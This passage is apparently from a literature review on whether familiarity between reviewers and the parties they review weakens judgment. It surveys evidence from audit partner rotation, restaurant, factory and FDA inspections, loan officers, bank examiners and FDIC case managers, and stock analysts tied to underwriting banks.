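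By their fifth year with a client, lead partners spent about 15% fewer hours on it than in their third. They may have worked faster because they knew the business, or checked less because they trusted the client. Bedard and Johnstone, whom Gipper and colleagues quote, cautioned in an earlier study that researchers can't separate learning from "decreased skepticism" without measuring quality. Since the quality measures mostly held steady, learning is the better explanation for the average client. The changes in hours were also larger among less experienced partners, who have more to learn.

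The fee pattern resembles the one in DeAngelo's model. In competitive local markets, fees dropped more in the first year and then rose faster. Partners therefore had a growing reason to keep the client happy, yet audits did not visibly weaken. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) found instead that clients pay higher fees after a rotation. But its method assumed that partners serve a full five years, which is doubtful given the early departures Gipper and colleagues counted.

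Large clients often meet the new partner long before the official change, because the incoming partner "shadows" the outgoing one. This can begin up to two years ahead. Gipper and colleagues infer the shadowing from partners' hours. At large clients, the lead partner's hours fell in the fifth year while the total for all partners rose, and the successor's hours didn't jump in the first year after the change. The two sets of figures come from different periods, but Dodgson and colleagues' interviews with 20 American partners support the inference. According to Biswas and colleagues' description of those interviews, the successor first joins as a "relationship partner" who makes no decisions.

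Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it probably also makes rotation a weaker test of whether familiarity affects judgment. A successor who has spent a year beside the old partner already knows the managers and has heard the old partner's opinion of them. If rotation changes little at such clients, this may be because it doesn't fully interrupt the relationship.

The effect of changing the lead partner also depends on who else changes. When a new review partner or senior manager arrived with the new lead partner, Gipper and colleagues found more restatement announcements, more warnings about weak controls, and more misstatements in the accounts that the new team approved. New teams may notice more old errors but prevent fewer new ones. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* (2022) found that, in audits where two partners sign the report, replacing one at a time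 was associated with more corrections and fewer restatements than replacing both together. Keeping someone who knows the client therefore does not seem to prevent a fresh look.

### Finding old errors and making new ones

Smaller American studies reach different conclusions about the value of a new partner's fresh look, partly because they measure different things. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, identified 171 mandatory changes after searching 1.3 million corporate filings. They found no material improvement after the changes. If anything, accounts audited by the new partner were more likely to need restating later, particularly when the audit firm itself was fairly new to the client. They urge caution because misstatements were rare and the sample was small.

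Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified partner changes from names in companies' correspondence with the SEC. They found no change in how often accounts were misstated after a new partner arrived, but companies discovered and announced more past errors. Companies also increased their allowances for tax savings they might never be able to use, which is a more cautious accounting treatment.

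Both studies are consistent with new partners catching their predecessors' mistakes but being no better at avoiding new ones. That is weak evidence of a familiarity threat, because inattention or commitment to earlier approvals could equally explain why the old partners didn't correct the errors. Laurion and colleagues also couldn't always tell whether a change was compulsory, so some changes may have happened because a problem was already coming to light.

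### Relationships that lasted longer than five years

Australian records cover partners before and after a five-year limit on their time with a client took effect in 2004. In a 2006 paper on the earlier period, Carey and Simnett found that partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might go out of business, and their clients were more likely to meet or beat profit targets. According to Biswas and colleagues, the decline in audit quality occurred only at audit firms outside the six largest.

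Biswas and colleagues examined 25,756 annual observations of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, including clients of small audit firms. Accruals quality did not change in the year after a mandatory rotation or over the new partner's later years. Only 17% of the partner changes were mandatory, while 55% were voluntary changes within the same firm and 28% came with a switch of audit firm. Quality improved from the second to the fifth year after a switch of audit firm, perhaps because the whole firm had to learn the client's business.

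The two Australian studies fit the idea that partners at smaller firms become more lenient only after five years or more. But the studies use different measures, and selection bias could explain much of the earlier result, since the partners in that study stayed that long because someone chose to keep them.

Research on Taiwan has not settled the effect of long tenure. Chi and Huang (2005) found that quality improved with a partner's tenure and then began to fall after about five years. Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that unusual accruals kept shrinking the longer partners stayed. Chi and colleagues (2009) found no significant effect of mandatory partner changes on accruals.

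US charities and other not-for-profit bodies that receive federal money can also keep the same lead partner for longer, because the law sets no limit, although most audit firms replace the partner after seven years anyway. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2018) studied auditors' opinions on these bodies' internal controls, and Gipper and colleagues describe the results as consistent with partner capture. Like the private companies in Bell and colleagues' study, these bodies have no stock market investors watching their accounts.

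### Why the countries differ

The studies probably disagree partly because they use different measures. Lennox and colleagues could count corrections made before publication, whereas most other researchers see only published accounts and errors that come to light later. A partner could demand more corrections in the final year without noticeably changing the average size of accruals.

A test for a steady trend can also miss a change that reverses partway through a partner's term. If partners obtained corrections in 60% of audits in their first and fifth years and 50% in the three years between (invented figures), a straight line fitted to those five numbers would be flat. Gipper and colleagues' working paper reports hours and fees year by year, but its main tests of quality estimate a single trend. This limitation can't explain all the null results, because Biswas and colleagues compared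 individual years and still found no difference in accruals.

American partners also face possible lawsuits from shareholders and inspections by the regulator. In Gipper and colleagues' data, 34% of inspected audits had a deficiency serious enough to appear in the regulator's report. Winn reports that, according to former staff, one Big Four firm fined partners $50,000 for each such deficiency. A successor's opinion may add little to that pressure. In Winn's experiment, a high risk of inspection increased effort even when the partner was not about to leave, so strong outside scrutiny might keep audits steady throughout the five years. In China, the change of partner may provide more of the scrutiny, though inspectors also operate there and partners sign reports in their own names.

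Audit firms' own precautions may also explain why accruals stay steady when the lead partner changes. Shadowing and extra first-year hours can prevent a dip in audit quality, while continuity in the team limits how much a new partner sees afresh. But Biswas and colleagues also found steady accruals at smaller Australian firms, which are less likely to have the staff for elaborate handovers, so neither American lawsuits nor large firms' procedures can be the whole explanation.

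Of the possible explanations, the length of the limit best fits the pattern of results. Signs of decline appear mainly where partners could stay longer than five years, and the better studies of partners who had to leave within five years find little decline. Gipper and colleagues say their results leave the effect of longer tenure unknown. Most of the evidence on tenure beyond five years is also open to selection bias.

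A lead partner's five-year term also involves less contact with the client than its length suggests. The median lead partner in Gipper and colleagues' data spends 293 hours a year on a client, or fewer than 1,500 hours over the full term, and many of those hours go to reading files or supervising staff. An embedded reviewer working 40 hours a week with a team would reach the same total in about nine months.

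## Inspection records: repeat visits by the same inspector

An inspector who returns to a site usually records fewer violations than one who has never been there. The reason may be leniency, fading attention or real improvement at the site. Government inspectors collect no fees from the businesses they inspect, which removes one of the financial ties that complicate research on auditors.

### Florida restaurants

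In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) used Florida's records of 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 state inspectors from 2003 to 2010. The inspectors arrived unannounced and checked 55 items, from food temperatures to the state of the floors. They recorded an average of 9.36 violations on their first visit to a restaurant, 27% more than the 7.38 they recorded on return visits.

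The number of violations recorded jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then fell gradually until the next new inspector came. General improvement can't explain the jump, because restaurants that had become cleaner under the old inspector should have stayed clean when someone else came.

The jump does not seem to result from the state sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. Jin and Lee found that a restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was slightly less likely to get a new inspector. New inspectors also recorded more violations when the change of inspector followed retirements and hiring in the local area, which no single restaurant could influence.

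### Restaurants that learn and inspectors who look less closely

Jin and Lee propose two causes for the gap. Restaurants may learn what their inspector cares about and neglect the rest, so that a newcomer with other interests finds more. Inspectors may also search everywhere on a first visit and later return mainly to the places where they found problems. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected violations) = a × new + s + h × (s − p) + other factors,

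where "new" is 1 on an inspector's first visit to a restaurant and 0 afterwards, s is how strict that inspector is across all restaurants, and p is how strict the previous inspector was. A positive h means that the restaurant had prepared for the wrong person. A positive a means that inspectors record more on a first visit regardless of who came before, which Jin and Lee interpret as greater attention.

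| Type of violation | Extra violations recorded by new inspectors, raw data | Extra violations compared with an inspector's second visit, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | 22% | 12.7% |

The raw gap is 27%, and the adjusted gap is 13% to 18%. Jin and Lee attribute the adjusted gap, about half to two thirds of the raw one, to fading attention, and the rest to differences between restaurants and between inspectors, and to trends over time.

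The evidence that restaurants adapt to their inspector is weaker. When the new inspector was 65% stricter than the last one, the restaurant's preparation for the previous inspector added only 1.9% to the critical violations recorded. It had no detectable effect on risk factors, and the estimate for non-critical violations had the opposite sign. These three categories are broad, so the analysis might not detect a restaurant that cleans only the shelf its inspector always checks. Jin and Lee therefore repeated the analysis separately for four common items. New inspectors recorded 4% to 17% more violations on each, so this kind of preparation is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

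### Attention or sympathy

Jin and Lee rule out capture with an argument rather than a statistical test. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861, so the expected fine was about $14 per inspection. A separate branch of the agency set the amount, and restaurants could appeal. Restaurants therefore had little reason to bribe an inspector, and any that wanted to would have done better to start on the first visit.

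This makes bribery and collusion unlikely, but it provides little evidence about sympathy, because an inspector who likes a manager may overlook a dirty fridge without getting anything in return.

The timing of the drop is better evidence against sympathy. Critical violations fell by 18% of the average count between an inspector's first and second visits, and by less than 1% between the second and third. Most of the drop therefore came after the inspector and the manager had met once, about six months earlier. Liking and trust that build up over years would produce a slower decline.

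However, the decline looks less abrupt in one of Jin and Lee's checks. When they used only cases in which the previous inspection was at most that inspector's third, the fall from the second visit to the third was about one-third as large as the fall from the first to the second. Inspectors may therefore also soften gradually after the initial drop.

Tiredness and routine evidently also reduce the number of violations inspectors record, even when the inspector and the manager are strangers. Each inspection already done that day lowered the count by about 4%, so inspectors recorded about 10% fewer violations on their fourth stop than on their first. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections recorded 18% to 27% more violations than experienced colleagues.

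Fading attention is therefore the best explanation for most of the drop, though Jin and Lee reach it largely by ruling out other explanations. The records contain only what inspectors wrote down, so an inspector who missed a dirty fridge and one who saw it and let it pass would leave the same record.

Familiarity also mattered much less than who the inspector was. Jin and Lee estimated that assigning inspectors at random would make more than 80% of inspections first visits and raise the average number of critical violations recorded from 1.6 to 1.9. They estimated that the average would rise to 5.0 if every inspector were as strict as the strictest one.

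### Supplier factories: familiarity compared with who pays

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for child labour, forced labour, unpaid wages, locked emergency exits and similar violations. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent did, so the effect of familiarity can be compared with the effect of who pays.

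Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time. The table shows how the number of recorded violations changed, with other factors held constant. The average was 6.5.

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more (2%) |
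| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Factory's second audit instead of its first | 0.9 fewer |
| Factory's third audit instead of its first | 2.2 fewer |

Familiarity had about half as large an effect as who paid for the audit, and two extra training courses would roughly offset it. The last two rows show that auditors recorded far fewer violations in a factory's later audits, whoever carried them out, presumably because factories fixed what earlier audits had exposed or got better at hiding it. If Short and colleagues had not adjusted for this decline, returning auditors would have looked much more lenient than they were.

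The estimate for familiarity is also less certain than the one for payment. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8% fewer violations, compared with 3% to 13% for payment. No auditor could count as familiar at a factory's first audit in the data. When Short and colleagues excluded those first audits, the familiarity effect shrank to about 3%, which could be due to chance, while the payment effect was about 9%. These records are therefore stronger evidence of a self-interest threat than of a familiarity threat.

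The inspection records don't show why returning auditors recorded fewer violations. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of an earlier version of their paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill said the result supported rotating auditors to prevent capture. In the final paper, they say they could not identify the mechanism, and they mention narrowed attention as well as cosy relationships as possible explanations.

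The effect may be smaller than in Florida because factory auditors often work in pairs, so a returning auditor may come with a colleague who is new to the site. Most factories also knew when the auditors were coming, which gave them time to prepare for both new and returning auditors.

### Drug and medical-device plants

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit drug plants to check that manufacturing is safe and consistent. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined 14,162 of these inspections from 1990 to 2003. They did not measure whether the same inspector had returned to a plant, so the study can't directly show whether familiarity softens judgment. As in Florida, inspectors differed greatly, and the strictest was 44 percentage points more likely than the average inspector to report a problem serious enough for official action.

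Macher and colleagues doubted that capture explained these differences, since capture gives inspectors no reason to become stricter with training and practice. Inspectors who had done more inspections in the past year were stricter, but the results for training were mixed. Inspectors who had taken a course on sterilisation reported serious findings more often, while those who had taken either of two other courses reported them less often.

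Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tracked repeat visits by the same inspector to medical device plants. They measured quality by whether a plant later had to recall a product, which did not depend on the inspector's report. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball says recalls are a more objective measure than violation counts because recalls are hard to manipulate.

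The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that familiar inspectors record fewer problems because the sites have become safer, since recalls should then have become rarer.

Inspection results also became less informative with repeat visits. A good result from an inspector new to the plant reliably predicted fewer recalls, but one from a returning inspector did not. Returning inspectors did not become visibly more lenient about the worst problems, however. The online appendix shows no detectable change in how often they reported problems serious enough for official action.

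In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen attributes the higher recall risk to plants relaxing their standards as they become familiar with an inspector. Recall risk would also rise if the inspector had stopped looking in certain places, even without any friendship. In the appendix, Ball and colleagues separate inspectors who made consecutive visits from those who returned after a colleague had inspected the plant. Recall risk rose with consecutive visits but was lower when a colleague had come in between. Sympathy for the managers doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should survive one visit by a colleague. The colleague may have found problems the first inspector had stopped checking for, or the plant may have stayed alert because it could not predict who would come next.

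Only 171 of the inspections were third visits, so the 57% figure is based on few cases. Inspectors were also more likely to return to plants that made the riskiest types of device. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and for each plant's recent recalls, but other differences may remain. A recall can also be a sign of good inspection. Macher and colleagues note that at drug plants, serious findings often lead the manufacturer to recall a product voluntarily.

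If inspectors do look less closely at plants they know and give them undeserved good reports, the effect may now last longer, because those reports could help the plants qualify for lighter inspections. FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026) reports that the FDA is piloting one-day inspections for facilities with a strong compliance history. Inspectors walk through the site and review only selected records.

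### Milder penalties on oil platforms

The penalty an inspector chooses measures leniency more directly than the number of violations recorded, which depends on both detection and reporting. Muehlenbachs and Cohen, in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement*, studied inspections of offshore oil and gas platforms. After the government closed one inspection office, platforms were assigned inspectors who had visited them less often, and sanctions became more severe. A 2013 version of the paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, also reports that inspectors who knew the offender better imposed milder sanctions.

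Fading attention explains the milder penalties less easily than it explains the Florida results, because an inspector has to notice a violation before choosing a penalty for it. An inattentive inspector might still miss the worst violations and penalise only minor ones. Inspectors may also have been milder out of sympathy, or because they knew a platform's record and could tell an isolated lapse from a habit. The office closure may also have brought in inspectors who were stricter with everyone.

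## Bank records: loan officers and government examiners

Bank records make it easier to tell leniency from good judgment, because borrowers later repay or default. Some banks also move loan officers between borrowers on a schedule, which provides a direct test of whether people report more honestly when they expect a successor. Such an effect is one explanation for the extra corrections in Chinese audit partners' final year.

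### Loan officers who expect to be replaced

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina and the 1,248 small and medium-sized firms they dealt with. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and, every month, rated its prospects of repaying. Officers could choose freely between ratings of 1 (safest), 2 and 3, but had to give firms in default a 4 or 5.

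The bank recommended that an officer stay with a firm for no more than three years. Of the relationships that reached their 34th month, 58% ended within the next three months, so officers knew roughly when a successor might arrive. Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. This helped them separate changes in the officer's judgment from changes in the firm's health that every lender could see.

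| Point in the relationship | Extra chance of default within a year for a firm rated 2 instead of 1 |
|---|---|
| End of first year | 20 percentage points |
| End of second year | None |
| End of third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, the difference between a 1 and a 2 added no information beyond other lenders' ratings. The officers' ratings had also become too optimistic. In the third year, officers downgraded more firms and the optimism disappeared.

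The first two years look like a familiarity threat, but the third does not, because by then the officers had known the firms longer than ever. Ratings improved in the same way among officers who ended up staying, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Ratings that a computer calculated from firms' accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern.

### Why officers report bad news first

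These officers were partly judging their own work, because they had recommended the loans they later rated. Hertzberg and colleagues argue that an officer who reports bad news about a firm therefore looks to the bank like a poor lender, but also like someone who is good at noticing trouble. If a successor finds the problem instead, the first officer looks bad at both.

A simplified version of their model, with invented percentages, shows how this can change an officer's choice. The bank initially thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or weak. Good officers make sound loans 80% of the time, and weak ones 20%. When a loan goes bad, a good officer notices 75% of the time, a weak one 25%, and a successor of unknown ability 50%. If the bank assumes that officers report any trouble they notice, it will update its opinion as follows.

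| What the bank learns | Chance that the first officer is good |
|---|---|
| The officer reports trouble | 43% |
| The officer reports nothing, and there is no successor | 52% |
| The officer reports nothing, and a successor reports trouble | 8% |
| The officer reports nothing, and neither does a successor | 62% |

An officer who knows about a bad loan looks better by keeping quiet if no successor is coming. When one is coming, keeping quiet has equal odds of yielding 8% or 62%, an average of 35%, so the officer does better to report the problem and get 43%. An officer in the second year has another reason to wait, because the firm may recover before anyone else looks. More than half of the firms rated 2 had not defaulted two years later.

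The officers' careers fit this account. Hertzberg and colleagues had no salary data, so they measured success by how much business the bank assigned to each officer. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year of a relationship later managed about 15% fewer firms. Those who downgraded a firm soon after taking it over had no detectable loss of business. When a successor made the downgrade, the previous officer lost much more business than officers who had made the downgrade themselves. The loss was two to four times as large according to the paper's introduction, and four to five times as large according to its detailed results.

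The pattern was absent among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were better established and whose careers suffered less from bad news. This counts against fondness for borrowers as the explanation, since fondness would not obviously disappear with age. Hertzberg and colleagues also argue against collusion, because a bank that suspected secret deals should have rewarded officers for reporting bad news midway through a relationship, and this bank did the opposite. But the bank may not have suspected any deals. The heavy penalty officers faced when a successor exposed them is better evidence against collusion, because it gave them a reason to report that didn't depend on a deal ending.

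Fear of a successor is therefore a well-supported cause of the third-year improvement. The cause of the earlier optimism is less certain, because officers may have liked their borrowers as well as wanting to protect themselves. It is also unclear whether they hid bad news or didn't look for it. Hertzberg and colleagues favour the view that they hid it, because the computer ratings predicted default equally well throughout. But officers had to collect the figures for those ratings every month, so the ratings don't show whether officers kept asking firms' owners difficult questions.

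### When a successor can't check

A loan officer has reason to fear a successor only if the bank can tell who was at fault for a bad loan. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied loans to farmers by a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers kept no financial records, so officers had to rely on impressions, such as whether a farmer seemed honest or had friends who would help in a bad year. Each loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so if an officer made a loan in the last months before moving, the successor had to collect it.

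Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers chose borrowers less carefully when someone else would be in charge at repayment. If the loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had failed to collect.

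Loans made late in an officer's posting did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed, so at least part of the problem arose when the officer made the loan. The handover may also have caused some defaults, for instance because the new officer didn't know the farmers. But whether the officer and farmer had dealt with each other before made no difference, which suggests that the loss of a personal relationship was not the main cause.

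Fear of a successor still had some effect at this bank. Officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to farmers with a past default, which any successor could find in the bank's files. But they became less careful about information a successor could not check. This difference is better evidence that checkable information matters than the contrast with Argentina, where the outcome was the accuracy of ratings on existing borrowers rather than the quality of new loans.

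The decline in effort resembles what Winn found in an experiment, where auditors planned less work for a client they were about to leave. Scheduled rotation can therefore encourage a reviewer to disclose problems that leave a record, but it can also weaken judgments that depend on impressions. Neither loan study isolates the effect of sympathy for the borrower.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

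Government bank examiners don't make the loans they assess, so they have less of their own work to defend. They inspect a bank's books, interview its managers and give it a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger.

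A state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), take turns examining many state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare how the two kinds of agency graded the same bank. Because the law set the order, federal examiners could not simply choose to visit when a bank was in trouble.

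Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest for management quality, which is probably the part of a bank's grade that leaves the most room for discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

This is evidence of institutional leniency rather than an effect of tenure. The study compared one agency with the other, not an examiner's early visits with later ones. Both agencies kept returning to the same banks, so growing familiarity would affect both and can't by itself explain why state examiners were milder. Replacing one state examiner with another would leave the agency's incentives and resources unchanged.

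Agarwal and colleagues trace the difference mainly to state agencies' concern for the local economy and their shortage of money and skilled staff. Of the explanations they compared, local unemployment had the largest effect. They found no support for the "revolving door" theory, in which examiners go easy on banks that might hire them later. An examiner can worry about local jobs without knowing anyone at the local bank, though state examiners may still feel closer to local bankers than federal examiners do.

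The leniency appears to have done harm. States with a larger gap between state and federal grades had more bank failures, and a larger gap at an individual bank predicted later distress. Some of the link across states may arise because a weak economy both makes state examiners more lenient and causes banks to fail.

### Strict examiners and private information

Individual examiners also differ in strictness. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) compared examiners who took turns leading examinations at banks in the same area. They predicted each bank's grade from its finances, then measured how far the actual grade differed from the prediction. If examiners take turns without regard to the banks' condition, none should keep getting unusually risky banks, so an examiner who is consistently harsher than predicted is probably stricter.

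The average departure was 0.12 of a grade, which is 20% larger than the gap between state and federal agencies. Not all of that is personal bias, because an examiner may have learned something the accounts didn't show. But the examiner's identity predicted the grade even when the banks' finances were alike. In simulations, a bank that would otherwise receive a satisfactory 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse at each examination, and a 5.0% chance of a 1, because of who examined it.

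Examiners gave about half the weight in the overall grade to their opinion of the bank's managers. Liking or trust would most easily influence that part of the grade, although the study does not show that either did. Examiners' opinions of managers also have some value. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners had given it an overall grade of 3 because of concerns about its management, although they graded every other component 2. Examiners' grades also predicted banks' later problems better than a simple formula did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that moderate limits on discretion could make grades more accurate, but replacing examiners with a formula would make the grades worse.

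Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, also found lasting differences in strictness between examiners. They analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 2005 and 2023. A statistical model based on earlier grades, accounts and market data explained 70% to 80% of the variation in grades. An examiner who graded other banks one grade more harshly than the model predicted tended to grade a given bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly.

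Examiners' overall strictness also changed over time. They were most lenient during the global financial crisis, strictest in 2014, and more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. As in the studies of audit firms, such a shift could be mistaken for an effect of tenure.

Access to private information also mattered. Grades departed further from the model when examiners worked on site, where they could question managers and watch operations. The difference was 0.027 of a grade, or 12% of the average departure, and came mainly from banks without publicly traded shares. Examiners based at least 50 miles away gave grades that were 0.033 closer to the model's than those nearby did.

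Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that examiners learn more when they are physically close to a bank. Their figures measure how far grades moved from the model, not whether they became more lenient, so they don't rule out some softening. However, the paper cites a 2021 study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela in which banks took more risk after supervisory offices closed and examiners had to travel further. By contrast, after an inspection office for offshore oil platforms closed, less familiar inspectors imposed harsher penalties. Less contact may make reviewers stricter about known problems but worse at finding hidden ones.

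Examiners vary so much in strictness that a single change of examiner is weak evidence about familiarity. A strict examiner who follows a lenient one will give a worse grade even if familiarity influenced neither of them. Researchers need many changes, or repeated grades from the same examiner, to separate the effect of familiarity from differences in strictness.

### Case managers at the FDIC

The FDIC replaces the examiners who lead its bank visits, but not the case managers who review their draft reports. Case managers work in regional offices and are the main contact for large banks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly asked whether the FDIC does enough to prevent regulatory capture.

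GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) lists personal relationships among the ways a bank can influence examiners, along with making confrontation unpleasant and cooperation rewarding. It notes that a large bank might use its social ties with examiners who work on its premises, such as the New York Fed's on-site teams. The FDIC's safeguards included rotating lead examiners and requiring several layers of review. But GAO found that managers sometimes failed to document clearly why they had concluded that a bank had fixed a problem. The FDIC also had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going to work, information it needed to decide whose past examinations to recheck.

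One of GAO's four recommendations was that case managers should document how examiners had considered high-risk areas missing from the final report. The FDIC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it described actions that GAO thought would address two of them if fully carried out.

In 2020 GAO treated case managers as a safeguard against captured examiners, but its *Bank Supervision* (2024) considered whether case managers might themselves be captured. GAO interviewed 109 federal bank examiners, including FDIC teams at four banks. FDIC staff at two of those banks said that managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One lead examiner didn't learn that findings were missing until seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners at two banks also described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks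 that may have been inappropriate.

GAO recommended that the FDIC require managers to consult examination teams before making substantive changes, and that it consider rotating case managers at its largest banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally rotate people in similar roles every five years. The FDIC limits lead examiners at large banks to five years, but a case manager can stay with the same bank indefinitely.

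The FDIC generally accepted the recommendation on consultation but rejected the one on rotation. It replied that case managers were themselves a defence against capture, seldom visited banks and handled an average of more than 26 banks each. It also argued that other officials reviewed important changes, that the other two regulators had no equivalent post, and that long-serving case managers provided continuity when lead examiners moved on. The caseload argument is weak when applied to the largest banks, because the average includes the many small ones.

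The FDIC's stronger objection was that GAO had relied on examiners' accounts without interviewing the managers involved, who might have removed findings because the facts didn't support them. GAO replied that it had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because they feared retaliation, and had asked FDIC management follow-up questions without revealing the details. In one of the cases, managers had added a violation without explanation, which was not lenient toward the bank.

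The interviews are evidence of poor consultation and possible bias, but they don't link either to how long a case manager had dealt with a bank. They also show a weakness in rotating only the people who carry out examinations. A new lead examiner may find a problem, but someone who has dealt with the bank for years can remove it from the report, so the bank never hears about it.

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the FDIC's chairman, again urged the agency to rotate case managers. By then the FDIC had introduced the consultation procedures, but it still did not require case managers at its largest banks to rotate.

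## Stock analysts: business ties and favours from management

Researchers can check a stock analyst's opinion against share prices sooner than they can check a bank examiner's grade against bank failures. Several analysts usually rate the same company at once, and some work for a bank that does business with it, so researchers can compare their ratings directly. Most of this research concerns money, but a smaller part concerns favours from managers and access to them, which are closer to a familiarity threat.

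### Who pays for the research

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage firm or investment bank and follows a group of companies, usually in one industry. The analyst talks to managers, customers and suppliers, forecasts profits, and rates each company's shares buy, hold or sell. The main readers are fund managers, who pay indirectly by trading through brokers whose research they find useful.

Investment banks also earn fees from underwriting, or arranging the sale of a company's new shares or bonds. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report that analysts who contributed to such deals in the 1990s could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. In surveys they cite, about 75% of executives taking their companies public said the research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing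 a bank. An internal Morgan Stanley memo that the Wall Street Journal published in 1992 set out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts also had a reason to be accurate, because their pay depended in part on an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions.

### Ratings from the underwriter's own analysts

Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, analysts at the banks that had led the share sales issued 112 new "buy" recommendations on these companies, and analysts at other firms issued 102. The table shows the average return on the recommended shares, minus the return on companies of similar size.

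| Period | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The one-year gap is 18 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, industry and timing. Because there are so few recommendations, the true gap could plausibly be between almost nothing and about 31 points.

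Lack of skill alone doesn't explain why the underwriters' analysts did worse. Michaely and Womack compared "buy" recommendations within each of 14 banks, and at 12 of them, the recommendations on new companies underwritten by other banks did better than those on the bank's own. If underwriting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied already listed companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They matched each rating by an analyst at the lead bank with an unaffiliated analyst's rating of the same company issued within 60 days, which produced 436 pairs.

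| Rating before the share sale | Lead bank's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Buy | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| Hold | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Sell or strong sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The two groups of analysts disagreed most on ratings, which are the hardest to prove wrong because they often come with no date or target. Their profit forecasts for the current year and the next, which anyone could check within two years, were almost identical. The lead banks' analysts expected slightly faster growth over five years (21.3% a year compared with 20.7%). Similarly, the Indian loan officers who were about to move became less careful only about things their successors couldn't check.

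However, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in how the shares performed after the two groups' ratings. They stopped measuring performance when an analyst changed a rating or dropped the company, whereas Michaely and Womack followed each share for a full year. Michaely and Womack also studied newly listed companies, whose shorter public record leaves more room for a biased opinion to mislead. In both papers, underwriters' analysts gave more favourable ratings, but only Michaely and Womack found that investors would have lost by following them.

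### Conflict of interest, selection or sincere belief

A company may choose the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of it. The analyst's ratings would then be unusually favourable even without any pressure. Similarly, long audit relationships can look good because the well-run clients stayed.

The analyst may also have come to believe in the company while working on the sale. Michaely and Womack compare this to parents who see their own children as special. The lead bank's analyst often helps to investigate the company and sell it to investors, so they have an earlier judgment to defend. About half of the underwriters' recommendations were for shares that had fallen more than 20% since they were first sold. This could reflect sincere belief, since an analyst who had thought the shares worth $18 might consider them a bargain at $14, but it could also reflect a bank's wish to prop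 up the price.

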